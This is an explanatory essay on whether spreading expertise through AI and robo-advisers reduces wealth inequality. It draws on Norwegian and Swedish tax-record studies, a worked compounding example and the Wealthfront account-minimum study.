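# Does spreading expertise through AI reduce inequality when advantage comes from assets?

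## Expertise, assets and two ways to measure a gap

Expertise is knowledge or skilled judgement that helps a person choose or act better, whether it comes from a professional, a course or an AI system. Lawyers, doctors and financial advisers charge for theirs, so people with money have usually had more of it than people without. AI models now answer many legal, medical and financial questions for little or nothing. It is hard to say how much this reduces inequality, because much of the advantage of rich households comes from assets. Assets are things people own that yield income or some other advantage, such as shares, housing, land, a business or computing capacity. Free advice does not by itself give a person more of them.

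Companies that build AI have raised this question publicly. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised in *Our principles* (2026) to resist AI's potential to "consolidate power in the hands of the few", chiefly by putting the technology in as many hands as possible. Meta argues in *The Future is for Everyone* that AI beyond human ability will favour individuals over institutions if everybody has it.

Michael Barr (2026), a governor of the US Federal Reserve, was more guarded in his speech *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*. He described one future in which AI gives millions of people skills that only the well-off could once acquire, and another in which the gains go mainly to those who own the AI. He thought it impossible to predict which was more likely.

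### Wealth, income and returns

Wealth is the value of everything a person owns minus what they owe. Income is what they receive in a year. A newly qualified surgeon with student loans may have a high income and negative wealth, while a retired farmer may have a low income and high wealth.

Gaps in income and wealth can move in different directions across a whole country. The Federal Reserve surveys American families' finances every three years, and its staff found in *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026) that income inequality had fallen slightly. Median income, that of the family in the middle, rose 7% after inflation, while mean income fell 6% because families near the top received less. Yet over the same three years, the median wealth of the poorest quarter of families dropped from $3,800 to $1,700, the news site Bureaucracy Times reported in *The Fed Calls Wealth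 Inequality "Little Changed." Its Own Tables Disagree* (2026). The site also discounted some of the good news on income because the earlier survey asked about 2021, when profits from selling shares and other assets hit a record and top incomes were unusually high.

Wealth is also more concentrated than income. The best-paid fifth of US households received 52% of all income in 2024, according to Barr. The richest 1% hold 32.5% of household wealth and the poorer half of the country holds 2.3% (Beren, 2026, *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth*). The poorer half held only 1.1% of company shares in early 2026, according to the central bank data behind FRED's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares*.

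Owners of assets earn a return on wealth, which is a year's income and price gains as a share of the wealth invested. Someone with $10,000 in shares who receives $200 in dividends and sees the shares rise by $300 over a year has earned 5%. If she keeps the $500 invested, a 5% return the next year applies to $10,500. According to Barr, this compounding is why the gap widens between people who already own growing assets and people who live on wages.

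### Ratio gap and dollar gap

The gap between two groups is commonly measured in two ways. The ratio gap is how many times as much one group has as the other, and the dollar gap is how many more dollars it has. One can shrink while the other grows, as happened in the United States between 2019 and 2022.

Aladangady, Chang and Krimmel (2023), in *Greater Wealth, Greater Uncertainty*, found that the ratio of the typical White family's wealth to the typical Black family's had fallen over those years, to about six. They attributed this to ownership of homes, shares and businesses rising relatively more among non-White families. The Federal Reserve's data for the same study give medians of $285,010 for White families and $44,890 for Black families. But Brookings' *Black wealth is increasing, but so is the racial wealth gap* reported that the dollar gap widened by $49,950 over the same period,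 to $240,120. The ratio can fall while the dollar gap widens because, when one group has six times as much wealth as another, the poorer group's wealth must grow six times as fast in percentage terms to keep the dollar gap constant.

The progress on the ratio did not last either. Between 2022 and 2025, median wealth fell by a quarter for Black households but rose for nearly every other racial and ethnic group (DeSilver, 2026, *The Median Wealth of Black U.S. Households Has Fallen by a Quarter*). Bureaucracy Times put the new ratio at nine to one, the highest since 2016.

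The ratio is the natural measure of whether a group is catching up. The dollar gap is a better measure of differences in power, because lawyers, election advertisements and data centres are priced in dollars. A household that doubles its wealth from $20,000 to $40,000 still cannot buy them on the scale that a multimillionaire can.

### Two households over thirty years

Suppose one household owns $20,000 and another owns $2,000,000. The richer one is well off but not exceptionally so. The wealthiest tenth of US families had a median net worth of about $4.94 million in 2025, according to *The Top 10% of Earners Have a Median Net Worth of $3,669,900* (FitzGerald, 2026). Both households invest their money for 30 years, reinvest every gain and add no savings. The poorer one earns 2% a year and the richer one 5%. These rates are round numbers, but economists have found differences in returns between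 richer and poorer households in Norwegian and Swedish tax records.

Each year multiplies the poorer household's wealth by 1.02 and the richer one's by 1.05. After 30 years they have:

- 20,000 × 1.02³⁰, or about $36,000
- 2,000,000 × 1.05³⁰, or about $8.64 million

The ratio started at 100 and is now about 239. It grows by roughly 2.9% a year (a factor of 1.05/1.02) for as long as the difference in returns lasts.

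Suppose both households get equally good advice, and it raises the poorer household's return to 5%. The richer household already earned 5%, so it gains nothing. This is close to a best case for the idea that cheap expertise reduces inequality. The poorer household ends with about $86,000, more than twice what it would have had without the advice, but the richer household still has 100 times as much. The dollar gap is only about 0.6% smaller than it would have been without the advice, and more than four times as large as it was at the start. To catch up, the poorer household would need to earn about 22% a year for three decades.

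Advice can also change how much people save. If the poorer household earns 5% and also saves $1,000 at the end of each year, it finishes with about $153,000, and the ratio falls to about 57.

| Situation | Poorer household | Richer household | Ratio gap | Dollar gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $20,000 | $2.00 million | 100 | $1.98 million |
| After 30 years at 2% and 5% | $36,000 | $8.64 million | 239 | $8.61 million |
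| Both earn 5% | $86,000 | $8.64 million | 100 | $8.56 million |
| Poorer household saves $1,000 a year, still at 2% | $77,000 | $8.64 million | 113 | $8.57 million |
| Both earn 5% and poorer household saves $1,000 a year | $153,000 | $8.64 million | 57 | $8.49 million |

So equal expertise can stop a relative gap from widening without closing it. Returns are proportional to what a household already has, so two households with the same rate of return stay the same multiple apart. Saving from wages can narrow the gap. A thousand dollars a year is 5% of the poorer household's starting wealth, and the richer household would have to save $100,000 a year to keep the ratio at 100.

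Saving out of wages can therefore add more than better returns, depending on the amounts. For a household starting with $20,000, raising the return from 2% to 5% adds about $50,000 over 30 years, while saving $1,000 a year at 2% adds about $41,000. Saving adds more once the household puts away more than about $1,240 a year. For a family starting with $1,700, the median for the poorest quarter, the better return adds only about $4,300, while saving $1,000 a year still adds about $41,000.

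The two steps together add about $117,000 to the poorer household's final wealth, about $26,000 more than the sum of what each adds alone. Economists call two things complements when they are worth more together than apart. A cheaper supply of one then raises the value of the other. Investment advice and money to invest are also complements, which can work against the poor because advice is worth more to people with more to invest. If advice raised each household's return by one percentage point, to 3% for the poorer and 6% for the richer, the poorer one would gain about $12,000 and the richer one about $2.8 million. The ratio of the richer household's final wealth to the poorer's would fall slightly, from 239 to 237, but the dollar gap would grow by a third.

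Who gains most from inexpensive AI advice depends largely on whether it gives the rich anything their advisers don't. A family that already pays a competent adviser may get little from a chatbot, in which case most of the gains go to people who had no adviser. But if AI finds investments or tax arrangements that even good advisers missed, people with large portfolios gain most.

The example leaves out taxes, fees and risk. Leaving out risk is the main problem, because investors usually get 5% instead of 2% by holding assets whose prices swing, and a household that may need its $20,000 for a new boiler cannot always wait for prices to recover. The richer household also spends nothing in the example. If it spent enough that its wealth grew at only 3% a year, it would end with about $4.85 million, and the ratio in the table's last row would be 32.

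### How expertise could narrow a gap

The example covers only advice on investing and saving. Expertise could also narrow gaps by raising people's pay, helping them avoid expensive mistakes, and protecting them from opponents with better advisers.

Barr's optimistic scenario relies on higher pay. He described an experiment in which college-educated professionals wrote short reports or analyses, first unaided and then with AI. With AI they finished in 40% less time, and the quality of their work rose by 18%. Those who had done worst on their own improved the most. Better work does not guarantee higher wages, since employers have less reason to pay extra for good writing when all their staff can produce it. And a raise narrows the wealth gap only if the worker saves some of it or uses it to pay off debt.

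Avoiding mistakes may be the most promising way for people with few assets to gain from AI. Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, give medical bills, legal and financial decisions, and starting a small business as everyday examples of what AI can help with. A family that pays a $2,000 bill it did not owe loses 10% of its wealth if it has $20,000, and 0.1% if it has $2,000,000. Advice that prevents the mistake saves both families the same amount, but it is worth a hundred times as much to the poorer family relative to its wealth. Such advice also helps a family with no savings, as long as it has bills, debts or benefits to get wrong.

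Protection from better-advised opponents works differently because one side's loss is the other's gain. A landlord who always brings a lawyer to court against tenants who never do has a positional advantage, meaning one that comes from having more than a rival and disappears when the rival has as much. Meta argues that if only one person had a superhuman AI lawyer, that person could win cases without deserving to, but if everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are today. For a tenant, that protection may be worth far more than any investment return. However, the argument assumes that the two sides are unequal only in expertise.

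### What could block it

The most obvious obstacle is having nothing to invest. An adviser can do little with $1,700, and many families have no spare wages to save. In 2025, 16% of US adults had not paid all their bills in the previous month, and 8% said their family sometimes or often lacked enough to eat, according to Fed Communities' *Economic Well-Being of US Households in 2025*. Altman seems to recognize the difficulty, since OpenAI's principles suggest that governments may need new economic models so that everyone shares in the value AI creates, which goes well beyond giving people access to AI.

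Access to a service means being able to use it, uptake means using it, and outcome means ending up better off. A gain in one does not guarantee a gain in the next. A tenant with a phone has access to a free chatbot, but there is no uptake if she never asks it about her eviction notice. If she asks, files the right form and still loses her home, there is uptake without a better outcome. Free versions of the kind Meta promises to billions of people guarantee only access. Uptake of AI has so far been uneven. Barr cites a Fed survey in which 43% of workers with a graduate degree had used AI in the previous month, against 10% of those with a high school education or less. Some of that difference surely reflects the jobs people do, since a roofer has fewer occasions to use a chatbot than an analyst.

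Even if both sides in a dispute have AI, one may be able to buy more of it. OpenAI's *AI for human agency* predicts that AI's usefulness "will scale directly with compute power", compute being the processing capacity that AI runs on. Meta plans to auction extra compute to users who want more than the free version provides. If OpenAI is right, a landlord with five hundred flats can outspend a tenant on AI much as he now outspends her on lawyers, and equal access to a basic model leaves his advantage in place. The effect would be weaker in disputes where extra effort soon stops helping. A routine eviction case has only so many possible defences, and once a free model has found them all, the landlord's larger budget helps him little. In a long commercial lawsuit over thousands of documents, extra spending can help far more.

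These obstacles affect some kinds of expertise more than others. Lack of money to invest makes investment advice nearly worthless, but it doesn't weaken a tenant's good legal defence. A richer rival can undo the benefit of legal help but doesn't affect whether a patient takes the right pill. Any kind of expertise can fail to help if people don't use the service.

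## Whether the rich invest better, in Norwegian and Swedish tax records

In the example of two households, the richer one earned 5% a year and the poorer one 2%, and investment advice could at most close that gap. Whether it could do so for real families depends on why richer people earn higher returns. If they know more about investing, an AI adviser could pass that knowledge on. If they take risks that poorer people can't afford, or own businesses that nobody else can buy into, advice would do much less. Norway and Sweden are good places to find out why, because both taxed wealth, and banks and brokers told the authorities what residents owned.

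### Returns in Norway

Fagereng, Guiso and colleagues (2020), in *Heterogeneity and Persistence in Returns to Wealth*, used the tax records of all Norwegian taxpayers from 2004 to 2015, which cover homes, private businesses and debts. They calculated each person's yearly return, after inflation, by adding up interest, dividends, the rental value of a home and any price gains, subtracting the interest paid on loans, and dividing the result by the value of the person's assets.

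The average return, weighted by wealth, was 3.8% a year. People at the 90th percentile of wealth earned returns 18 percentage points higher than people at the 10th, or 10 points higher after tax. Much of that gap comes from interest on debt rather than better investing. The poorest fifth of Norwegians owe more than they own. Someone with $1,000 in the bank and a $5,000 loan at 10% pays $500 a year in interest, a return of about minus 50% on the $1,000. When Fagereng and colleagues looked only at financial wealth, such as deposits and shares, the gap between the same percentiles was 1.6 points.

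Returns rose fastest at the very top. A dollar invested in 2004 had grown to about $2.40 by the end of 2015 for people who finished in the richest 0.1%, and to $1.50 for people at the 75th percentile, or roughly 8% a year against 4%. The comparison exaggerates the advantage of being rich because it ranks people by their wealth in 2015, and some were at the top only because their investments had done so well.

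Fagereng and colleagues also checked whether the same people did well year after year. Age, education, wealth, debt and the types of assets a person held explained about a third of the variation in returns. Adding a constant for each person, to capture how far they consistently beat or trailed the prediction, raised this to a half. The constant was 7.7 percentage points higher at the 90th percentile than at the 10th. Still, these lasting differences between people made up only about a quarter of the variation that the other factors could not explain, and the rest came from one-off swings, or luck.

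Good returns ran only weakly in families. If a father ranked ten places higher out of a hundred for his return on net worth, his child ranked about 1.6 places higher on average. Allowing for the wealth and education of both barely changed this. Children of fathers with extraordinary returns mostly had returns closer to the average.

### How much of it is pay for risk

Fagereng and colleagues thought that rewards for taking risk only partly explained the higher returns of wealthier Norwegians. Wealthier people earned higher returns even within the same asset class, and those who were richer in 2004 earned higher returns over the next 11 years, after adjusting for how much their returns varied.

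The Norwegian study's most direct test of whether some people invest better used bank deposits. Norway's deposit guarantee covers about $260,000, so smaller accounts carry no risk, yet some people consistently earned more on them than others. People with more schooling tended to use banks that paid better rates.

Bach, Calvet and Sodini (2020), in *Rich Pickings?*, came to a different conclusion about Sweden. They had data on every resident's holdings from 2000 to 2007, down to the individual bank account, share, property and private firm. Because a few years of returns are mostly noise, they estimated each household's expected return. They measured how strongly each asset moved with share markets, house prices and other broad sources of risk, then used decades of data on how much investors had earned for bearing those risks.

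The median household's assets had an expected return 3.6 percentage points a year above that of Swedish Treasury bills, which are close to riskless. For the richest 0.01%, the gap was 7.9 points. But their returns also varied more, with a yearly standard deviation of 32% against 8% for the median household, so the richest earned less for each unit of risk. Bach and colleagues also compared households' actual returns with those of a passive portfolio with the same risks. The two differed by less than 0.3 points a year in every wealth group, and the richest 0.01% did no better than the passive portfolio.

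They found the same pattern among US charitable foundations over 28 years. Foundations with more than $5 billion earned 4.3% a year above the risk-free rate, and those with under $1 million earned 3.0%. The large foundations had invested more heavily in shares, and the extra risk accounted for the difference.

Taking more risk does not reliably make a household richer. An investor who loses 50% one year and gains 50% the next has an average return of zero but is down 25%. Bach and colleagues estimated that, over 36 years, the median Swedish household's assets would compound on average at about 2.9 percentage points a year above the Treasury bill rate, while the assets of the richest 0.01% would compound at 2.3 points below it. The high average returns at the top come from a few households that make very large gains, while many others lose money.

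The two teams disagree partly because they measured different things. Fagereng and colleagues used the returns people actually received, since those are what make wealth grow. Bach and colleagues replied that this approach needs much longer records to separate skill from luck. They also valued private firms differently and counted free banking services as part of what depositors earn. Counting those services removes most of the difference between people who shop around for a good savings rate and people who don't, which is the strongest Norwegian evidence that knowledge matters. Norwegian households also own few shares and funds, worth 7.6% of GDP on average compared with 34.3% in Sweden, so risky investments can explain less of their returns. The most reasonable reading is that the rich are no better at picking investments, but some people get better deals on savings and loans.

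### What advice could supply

Of the possible causes of higher returns, knowledge is the easiest for an AI adviser to supply. Among Norwegians with similar wealth and similar portfolios, college graduates earned returns about 0.6 percentage points higher than people who stopped at high school, and those with degrees in economics or business earned another 0.13 points. Fagereng and colleagues calculated that this combined advantage could leave someone who saves a fixed sum every year for 40 years with about 25% more at retirement, though with a starting return of 4% the figure is closer to 19%. Graduates in economics or business also borrowed at interest rates about half a point lower than people who stopped at high school. Education may be a proxy for things like patience or a well-connected family, so advice alone might achieve less. But finding a better savings account or a cheaper loan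 is simple and adds no risk.

Advice could also persuade people to take more risk. The median Swedish household kept about a fifth of its financial portfolio in shares and funds, while the richest 0.01% kept three fifths. Bach and colleagues attributed about 2.4 percentage points a year, two thirds of the gap in expected returns on financial wealth, to this difference. But the median Norwegian had only about $16,000 in financial wealth, on which 2.4 points is less than $400 a year. Robo-advisers, which manage portfolios automatically, offer a test of whether small investors gain from taking more risk.

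Advice cannot make a family better able to bear losses, and one that may need its savings soon could end up worse off if a chatbot persuades it to buy shares just before a crash. Pooling savings can help with this. Swedish pension funds invested heavily in shares on behalf of people who had little say, and the expected return on pension wealth was 3.5 percentage points above Treasury bills, compared with 1.2 points above for the median household's own financial portfolio.

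Having more money brings advantages that have nothing to do with knowledge. Norwegian banks pay higher interest on larger balances. Doubling a deposit was associated with an interest rate about 0.26 percentage points higher, compared with about 0.05 points for four more years of schooling. The rich also borrow more cheaply. Swedish households between the 10th and 20th percentiles of wealth paid 7 points above the Treasury bill rate on their debts, while the richest 0.01% paid 1 point above it. Bach and colleagues attribute this to larger loans and a lower risk of default. An AI system can tell a borrower which lender is cheapest, but it can't lower her risk of default.

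Bach and colleagues tested whether wealth itself raises returns by comparing adult twins, who shared a family background but lived in separate households. They found that the effect of wealth on expected returns was almost as large within pairs as across the whole population. So people seem to invest differently once they are richer, mostly by taking more risk.

Cheap advice could remove one disadvantage of having a small portfolio. An hour of investment research earns far less on $10,000 than on $10 million, so it is rational for small investors to skip it, or to pay for help only if it is very cheap. AI makes research quick and cheap enough to be worthwhile for them too, although large investors will also use it.

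Private businesses are the hardest advantage to share. They made up 85% of the assets of the richest 0.01% of Norwegians, but only 2% of the assets of people between the 50th and 90th percentiles. Their average return, weighted by value, was 10.4% a year, while the median was only 0.5%. Investing in one usually means owning a stake in a company you help run, so lowering a minimum investment would not give others access. Bach and colleagues found that Swedish private firms returned no more than their risk justified. Fagereng and colleagues suspected that talent for running a business also mattered. Among Norwegians who began in the poorest tenth, 21% of business owners reached the richest tenth within 11 years, compared with 7% of everyone else. But many in that poorest tenth had large assets and larger debts, so they were not poor in the ordinary sense. Advice might help someone run a firm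 well, but it would not provide the money to start one.

### Dividing the gap by cause

Returns are only one reason some people are much richer than others. *Why Are the Wealthiest So Wealthy?* (Hubmer, Halvorsen and colleagues, 2026) follows Norwegian households from 1993 to 2019 and compares the richest 0.1% of each age group with households in the middle. At ages 50 to 54, the top group owned about 124 times the average household's wealth. The paper calculates how much less wealth the top group would have had with the saving rate, returns, inheritances or labour income of middle households.

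The answer depends on which change is made first. In the earlier example of a household with $20,000, raising its return from 2% to 5% adds about $50,000 if it saves nothing from wages, but about $76,000 if it already saves $1,000 a year. Hubmer and colleagues averaged the results across every possible order, which in the example would attribute about $63,000 to the higher return. Their estimates for the richest 0.1% appear below.

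| Group | Higher saving rate | Inheritances | Higher returns | Higher labour income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, ages 45 to 64 | 36% | 31% | 28% | 5% |
| "New Money", by age 50 | 50% | −1% | 38% | 13% |
| "Old Money", by age 50 | 31% | 42% | 26% | 1% |

The New Money, a quarter of the group, began adult life with debts that on average exceeded their assets. The Old Money, another quarter, were already in the richest 0.1% of their age group in their mid-twenties. Returns mattered most for the New Money, who put much of their wealth into private businesses.

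Estimates of the share of the wealth gap that comes from returns have been fairly stable. Halvorsen, Hubmer and colleagues (2023), in *Why Are the Wealthiest So Wealthy?*, put it at 27%, and Hubmer, Halvorsen and colleagues (2024) put it at 23%. The share attributed to inheritance depends much more on definitions. The 2023 version attributed just 1% of the gap to inheritances, but it counted the wealth that people held at the start separately, at 32%.

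Saving and returns are also hard to separate among the richest. Hubmer and colleagues counted price gains as income even if the owner had not sold, so a founder whose company rises in value by $10 million, and who spends $1 million, has saved 90% of that income. This is very different from saving part of a wage, and only someone whose assets already earn a great deal can do it.

Bach and colleagues found a much larger role for returns in year-to-year changes. They calculated how the share of Swedish wealth held by the richest 1% would have moved between 2000 and 2007 if households had differed only in their existing wealth and their returns. The calculated changes had a correlation of 0.98 with the actual ones. This is strong evidence that asset prices drive short-run movements in top wealth, but weaker evidence about how people became rich, because a family that inherited a company and a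 founder who built one both gain when the company's value rises.

Below the top, wages matter more. In Norway, labour income is the largest part of lifetime resources for everyone except the richest 1% (Black, Devereux and colleagues, 2023, *Where Does Wealth Come From?*). Inheritance also seems to matter little for most people. *The (Un)Importance of Inheritance* (Black, Devereux and colleagues, 2025) adds up Norwegians' earnings after tax, government transfers, gifts and inheritances, allowing for the growth of money received earlier. The 2022 working paper reported that gifts and inheritances were a small share of this total at every level of wealth, and important only for people with very wealthy parents. This is compatible with the large role of inheritance among the richest 0.1%, since few people have parents that rich. Hubmer and colleagues likewise found that, lower down in the richest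 tenth, returns and inheritances explained less of the lead over middle households, while saving and labour income explained more.

So higher returns account for about a quarter of the lead of the richest 0.1%, and those returns reflect compensation for risk, business success and luck as well as knowledge. A quarter still overstates what advice could do, because it measures how much poorer the rich would be with ordinary returns, whereas advice would raise everyone else's returns. In the example of the two households, cutting the richer one's return from 5% to 2% would shrink the dollar gap after 30 years by 58%, while raising the poorer one's return would shrink it by 0.6%.

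## Robo-advisers and the account minimum cut at Wealthfront

If richer people earn higher returns mainly by taking more risk, small savers might close some of the gap by holding a sensible mix of shares and bonds. Robo-advisers sell such a mix cheaply because software does most or all of the work. In July 2015 Wealthfront, one of the largest American robo-advisers, cut its account minimum from $5,000 to $500. In *Robo Advisors and Access to Wealth Management*, Reher and Sokolinski (2024) used the cut to study who joins when such a service becomes easier to afford, and how much they gain.

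### How a robo-adviser works

Wealthfront's clients filled in a questionnaire about their age, income, savings and reactions to hypothetical investment choices. Software used the answers to give each client one of 20 risk scores, and each score had its own mix of ten exchange-traded funds, which investors can buy and sell like shares. Most of the funds tracked share or bond indexes, and the others covered property and commodities. Older and less wealthy clients got more bonds and fewer shares. About a third of clients chose a score other than the recommended one, though rarely a very different one.

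Wealthfront then bought the funds and kept the mix steady by rebalancing. Suppose a client puts in $2,000, with 60% in shares and 40% in bonds, and the shares rise by 20%. She now has $1,440 in shares and $800 in bonds, so shares make up about 64% of her account. The software sells $96 of shares and buys bonds to get back to 60%. Clients don't have to approve each trade, so their results don't depend on whether they follow advice.

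Many robo-advisers also try to lower their clients' tax bills. When a fund falls in value, the software sells it and buys a similar one. The client's investments barely change, but she can set the loss against taxable gains. This helps most with large taxable accounts and does nothing inside a retirement account, where gains aren't taxed each year. Reher and Sokolinski left this tax benefit out of their calculations and valued only the basic portfolio.

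At the time, Wealthfront charged nothing on accounts under $10,000 and 0.25% a year on larger ones. According to Sharma's *Robo Advisors*, it later charged 0.25% on small accounts too, or $5 a year on $2,000. Flat fees take a much larger share of small accounts. Betterment, a rival with no minimum, charged $3 a month on accounts under $10,000 unless the client deposited $100 every month. That fee came to 7.2% a year on a $500 account.

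### Who joined

Before the cut, 37% of Americans had less than $5,000 in liquid assets, which include cash, savings accounts, shares, funds and retirement accounts, so they could not have opened an account without borrowing. Median liquid assets were $17,000.

Reher and Sokolinski obtained Wealthfront's records of weekly deposits by 9,702 clients from December 2014 to February 2016, along with each client's self-reported age, income and liquid assets. They grouped the clients by where they ranked among all Americans. They define the middle class as the second and third fifths of the population, with liquid assets of $1,000 to $42,000, which most Americans would call lower-middle class, and the upper class as everyone with more.

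The upper class could generally afford the old minimum, so any change in how many of them joined probably had another cause, such as a good year for shares. Reher and Sokolinski therefore compared the change in middle-class joining with the change in upper-class joining, a method called difference-in-differences. It works only if joining would have followed the same trend in both groups without the cut. The trends matched in the months before the cut, and then middle-class joining jumped in July 2015.

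The size of first deposits also suggests that the minimum was the cause. Before the cut, 55% of middle-class clients started with almost exactly $5,000, as one would expect if many wanted to put in less. Afterwards only 9% did, and two thirds of new middle-class clients started with less than $5,000. Wealthfront had run a television campaign that peaked just before the cut, but the middle-class response was not detectably larger in states with heavier advertising.

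The middle class made up about 15% of existing clients and 30% of new ones. Reher and Sokolinski (2022) estimated in *Automation and Inequality in Wealth Management*, an earlier version of the study, that the cut raised the number of middle-class clients by 110%. The published estimate is 108%. The cut raised the total number of clients by only 13%. The poorest fifth of Americans still did not join. They had less than $1,000 each, so even the new minimum would have taken more than half their savings.

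The doubling also started from a small base. About 1,600 middle-class people joined in the eight months after the cut. Most new clients were still well off, with median liquid assets of $100,000. The new middle-class clients had a median age of 28 and a median income of $60,000, which suggests people early in decent careers more than people likely to stay poor.

### What the service was worth

Reher and Sokolinski valued the service using a model of a person who works from 25 to 65 and decides each year how much to spend. She puts the rest into a safe asset, a portfolio she runs herself, or a robo portfolio with a minimum deposit.

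The portfolio data came from 1,913 investors who had linked their brokerage accounts to a free Wealthfront tool, which showed them the portfolio the company would have given them instead. The middle-class investors' own portfolios had an average expected return of 8.0% a year with a standard deviation of 20.9%, while the matching Wealthfront portfolios had an expected return of 10.2% and a standard deviation of 13.7%. Most of the investors' money was in individual shares and actively managed funds. Upper-class investors who managed their own money fell short by the same amount, which fits the Swedish evidence that the rich are no better at picking investments.

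In the model, the lower minimum made the middle-class people who joined because of it as well off as if they could spend 0.77% more every year of their lives. Reher and Sokolinski then removed one advantage of the robo portfolio at a time and recalculated the gain.

| Robo portfolio in the model | All new middle-class clients | Ages 25 to 35 | Ages 56 to 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As Wealthfront offered it | 0.77% | 0.58% | 1.68% |
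| No better diversified than the client's own | 0.22% | 0.11% | 0.80% |
| No extra exposure to bonds | 0.20% | 0.15% | 0.58% |
| No extra tilt by company size or value | 0.46% | 0.32% | 1.31% |
| Same exposure to the share market | 0.71% | 0.54% | 1.60% |
| No adjustment for age | 0.34% | 0.34% | 0.73% |
| No adjustment for wealth | 0.37% | 0.33% | 0.88% |

The losses add up to more than the whole gain because the features are complements. Diversification and bonds mattered most. Exposure to the share market hardly mattered, because these investors already owned shares. Diversification reduced risks that earned them no extra return, such as having half their money in two companies. The study therefore provides little evidence about the benefit of bringing people into the share market for the first time.

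The value of the bonds is less certain. Reher and Sokolinski estimated it from returns up to 2017, which include more than three decades when falling interest rates pushed up bond prices. Future investors can't count on rates falling that way again.

The abstract describes the biggest winners as middle-aged, but the threefold gain went to people aged 56 to 65. Those aged 36 to 55 gained 0.59%, about the same as the youngest group. In the model, joining under the old minimum becomes worthwhile once a person has about $25,000 to $30,000. A typical 25-year-old without an account reaches that level after about 3% of her remaining working life. A 55-year-old with the same savings has fewer earning years left and would, on average, spend half of them without an account.

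The 2022 version estimated a larger gain of 2%, about the same as if the return on shares over safe assets permanently rose by four percentage points a year. It attributed 65% of the gain to better diversification, 15% to exposure to risks that pay a return and 20% to clients choosing to invest more in risky assets. The oldest group's advantage over the youngest was only 22%. The published version describes its smaller gain as moderate. Part of the change probably comes from the assumed dislike of risk, which was 9 on a standard scale in the 2022 model and 4 in the later one. The more people dislike risk, the more they value a steadier portfolio. Because the estimate changed so much between versions, it is useful only as a rough guide.

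The dollar gain depends heavily on what clients do later. A new client earning $60,000 might spend $50,000 a year, and 0.77% of that is $385. But the median new middle-class client deposited only $2,000, on which an extra 2.3 percentage points of return is $46 a year. Earning $385 would take an account of nearly $17,000. Lower risk is worth something too. If the median client took as much risk as before but earned Wealthfront's return per unit of risk, her expected return would rise by 7.4 points, or $148 a year.

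The rest of the gain comes from money that the model expects her to add over her lifetime. Within the period studied, 72% of new middle-class clients did deposit more, but most later deposits by new clients were smaller than the first. The economist Jonathan Reuter raised the same problem at a conference in *Discussion of "Automation and Inequality in Wealth Management"* (2022), where he could not see how investing $2,000 out of $18,000 could raise welfare by 2%. The later figure of 0.77% is easier to believe, though it still depends on a forecast of how people will save for decades.

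The cut narrowed a gap in access, since wealthier people could already have joined, but it did little to change the gap in wealth. Moving from a self-managed portfolio to Wealthfront's raised expected returns by 2.3 percentage points for the upper class as well. That is $4,600 a year on $200,000, the median liquid assets of clients who had joined before the cut.

### Could households judge the service?

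Reuter's broader doubt was about people who had not joined Wealthfront. Its clients had heard of robo-advisers, trusted them and expected to benefit, and those who supplied the portfolio data had even shared their account details. Other people may distrust algorithms or overrate their own investing, and a lower minimum would not help them. Reuter also questioned whether middle-class households could work out what robo-advice was worth. He accepted that they could ignore the cost while small accounts were free, but the free tier also limited how much money could benefit from the advice.

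Reher and Sokolinski's best reply is that their model, in which people join only when it benefits them, reproduces the general pattern of who joined. But it predicted that the middle class would make up 43% of new clients, and the real figure was 28%. Distrust and ignorance could explain the shortfall, but so could many other things the model leaves out. Reher and Sokolinski also argue that less sophisticated investors would gain more than their sample did, because the software assigns the same portfolio to everyone who gives the same answers. That seems right for anyone who signs up, but it doesn't make less sophisticated investors more likely to sign up.

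Reuter also asked why people would know that a robo-adviser could beat their own choices but not that a target-date fund could. Such a fund holds shares and bonds and moves towards bonds as a chosen retirement year approaches. The published study estimates that someone who already held one would gain only 0.23% from Wealthfront's lower minimum. So about 70% of the benefit was already available in a single fund, and the Vanguard fund used in the comparison had a minimum of $1,000. Many of the investors seem to have lacked the knowledge, or the push, to buy one.

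Reuter also pointed out that most middle-class households had no robo-adviser in their workplace retirement plan, so the service could reach only their much smaller taxable accounts. The 2022 version had added a compulsory retirement plan to the model, which raised the gain to 3.3% because people who must lock away a tenth of their pay put more value on an account they can draw on. This doesn't really answer Reuter, whose concern was how little money the software could manage. The published version leaves workplace plans out, on the grounds that only 26% of people in the poorer three fifths get retirement support from an employer. For those who do, a good default fund may manage more of their money than any app.

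### Badly diversified investors gained most

Evidence from other services suggests that people who were investing badly gain the most. D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi (2019), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising*, studied an Indian brokerage firm that gave its clients a free tool called Portfolio Optimizer. It took a client's shares, added as many as 15 heavily traded ones, and used three years of daily prices to calculate the mix with the best return for its risk. The client could then make all the trades with one click.

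Clients who used the tool were similar in age and sex to those who didn't, but they had more money with the firm and traded more. Their gains depended on how many stocks they already owned. According to D'Acunto and colleagues' 2018 version, clients with one or two stocks roughly doubled the number they held, and their portfolios became much less volatile and performed better. Clients with more than ten saw no significant improvement in performance, and they traded more, so they paid more in fees. The tool also reduced some common mistakes in both groups. For example, the measured tendency to sell winning stocks too readily while holding on to losing ones fell by about 30%.

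Clients eager to use the tool might have changed their behaviour even without it. To check, D'Acunto and colleagues looked at days when the firm's advisers phoned clients to promote the tool. They compared clients who answered and tried it with clients who missed the call, and the results held.

Rossi and Utkus (2024), in *The diversification and welfare effects of robo-advising*, examined a large American robo-adviser whose clients had previously managed their own investments. The service moved them into index funds, lowered their fees and improved their returns for the risk they took. Here too, the gains were larger for people who had been less diversified. Those people did not necessarily have little money. A well-paid engineer with all her savings in her employer's shares could gain far more from these services than a careful saver with $3,000 in an index fund.

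### Chatbots as investment advisers

A chatbot has no minimum deposit, and people can ask it about more than their portfolio, including whether they should be investing at all. But they usually have to carry out its advice themselves, while a robo-adviser does that for them.

Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, found that following advice from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 would bring people closer to what economic theory recommends over a lifetime. More of them would own diversified share funds, they would hold fewer shares as they aged, and they would keep larger emergency savings. But the advice varied with a person's gender, financial literacy and experience with AI. Men and women got different recommendations about how much to put in shares. Two thirds of the difference arose because they wrote different prompts, and the other third because the model responded differently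 to identical prompts labelled as coming from a man or a woman.

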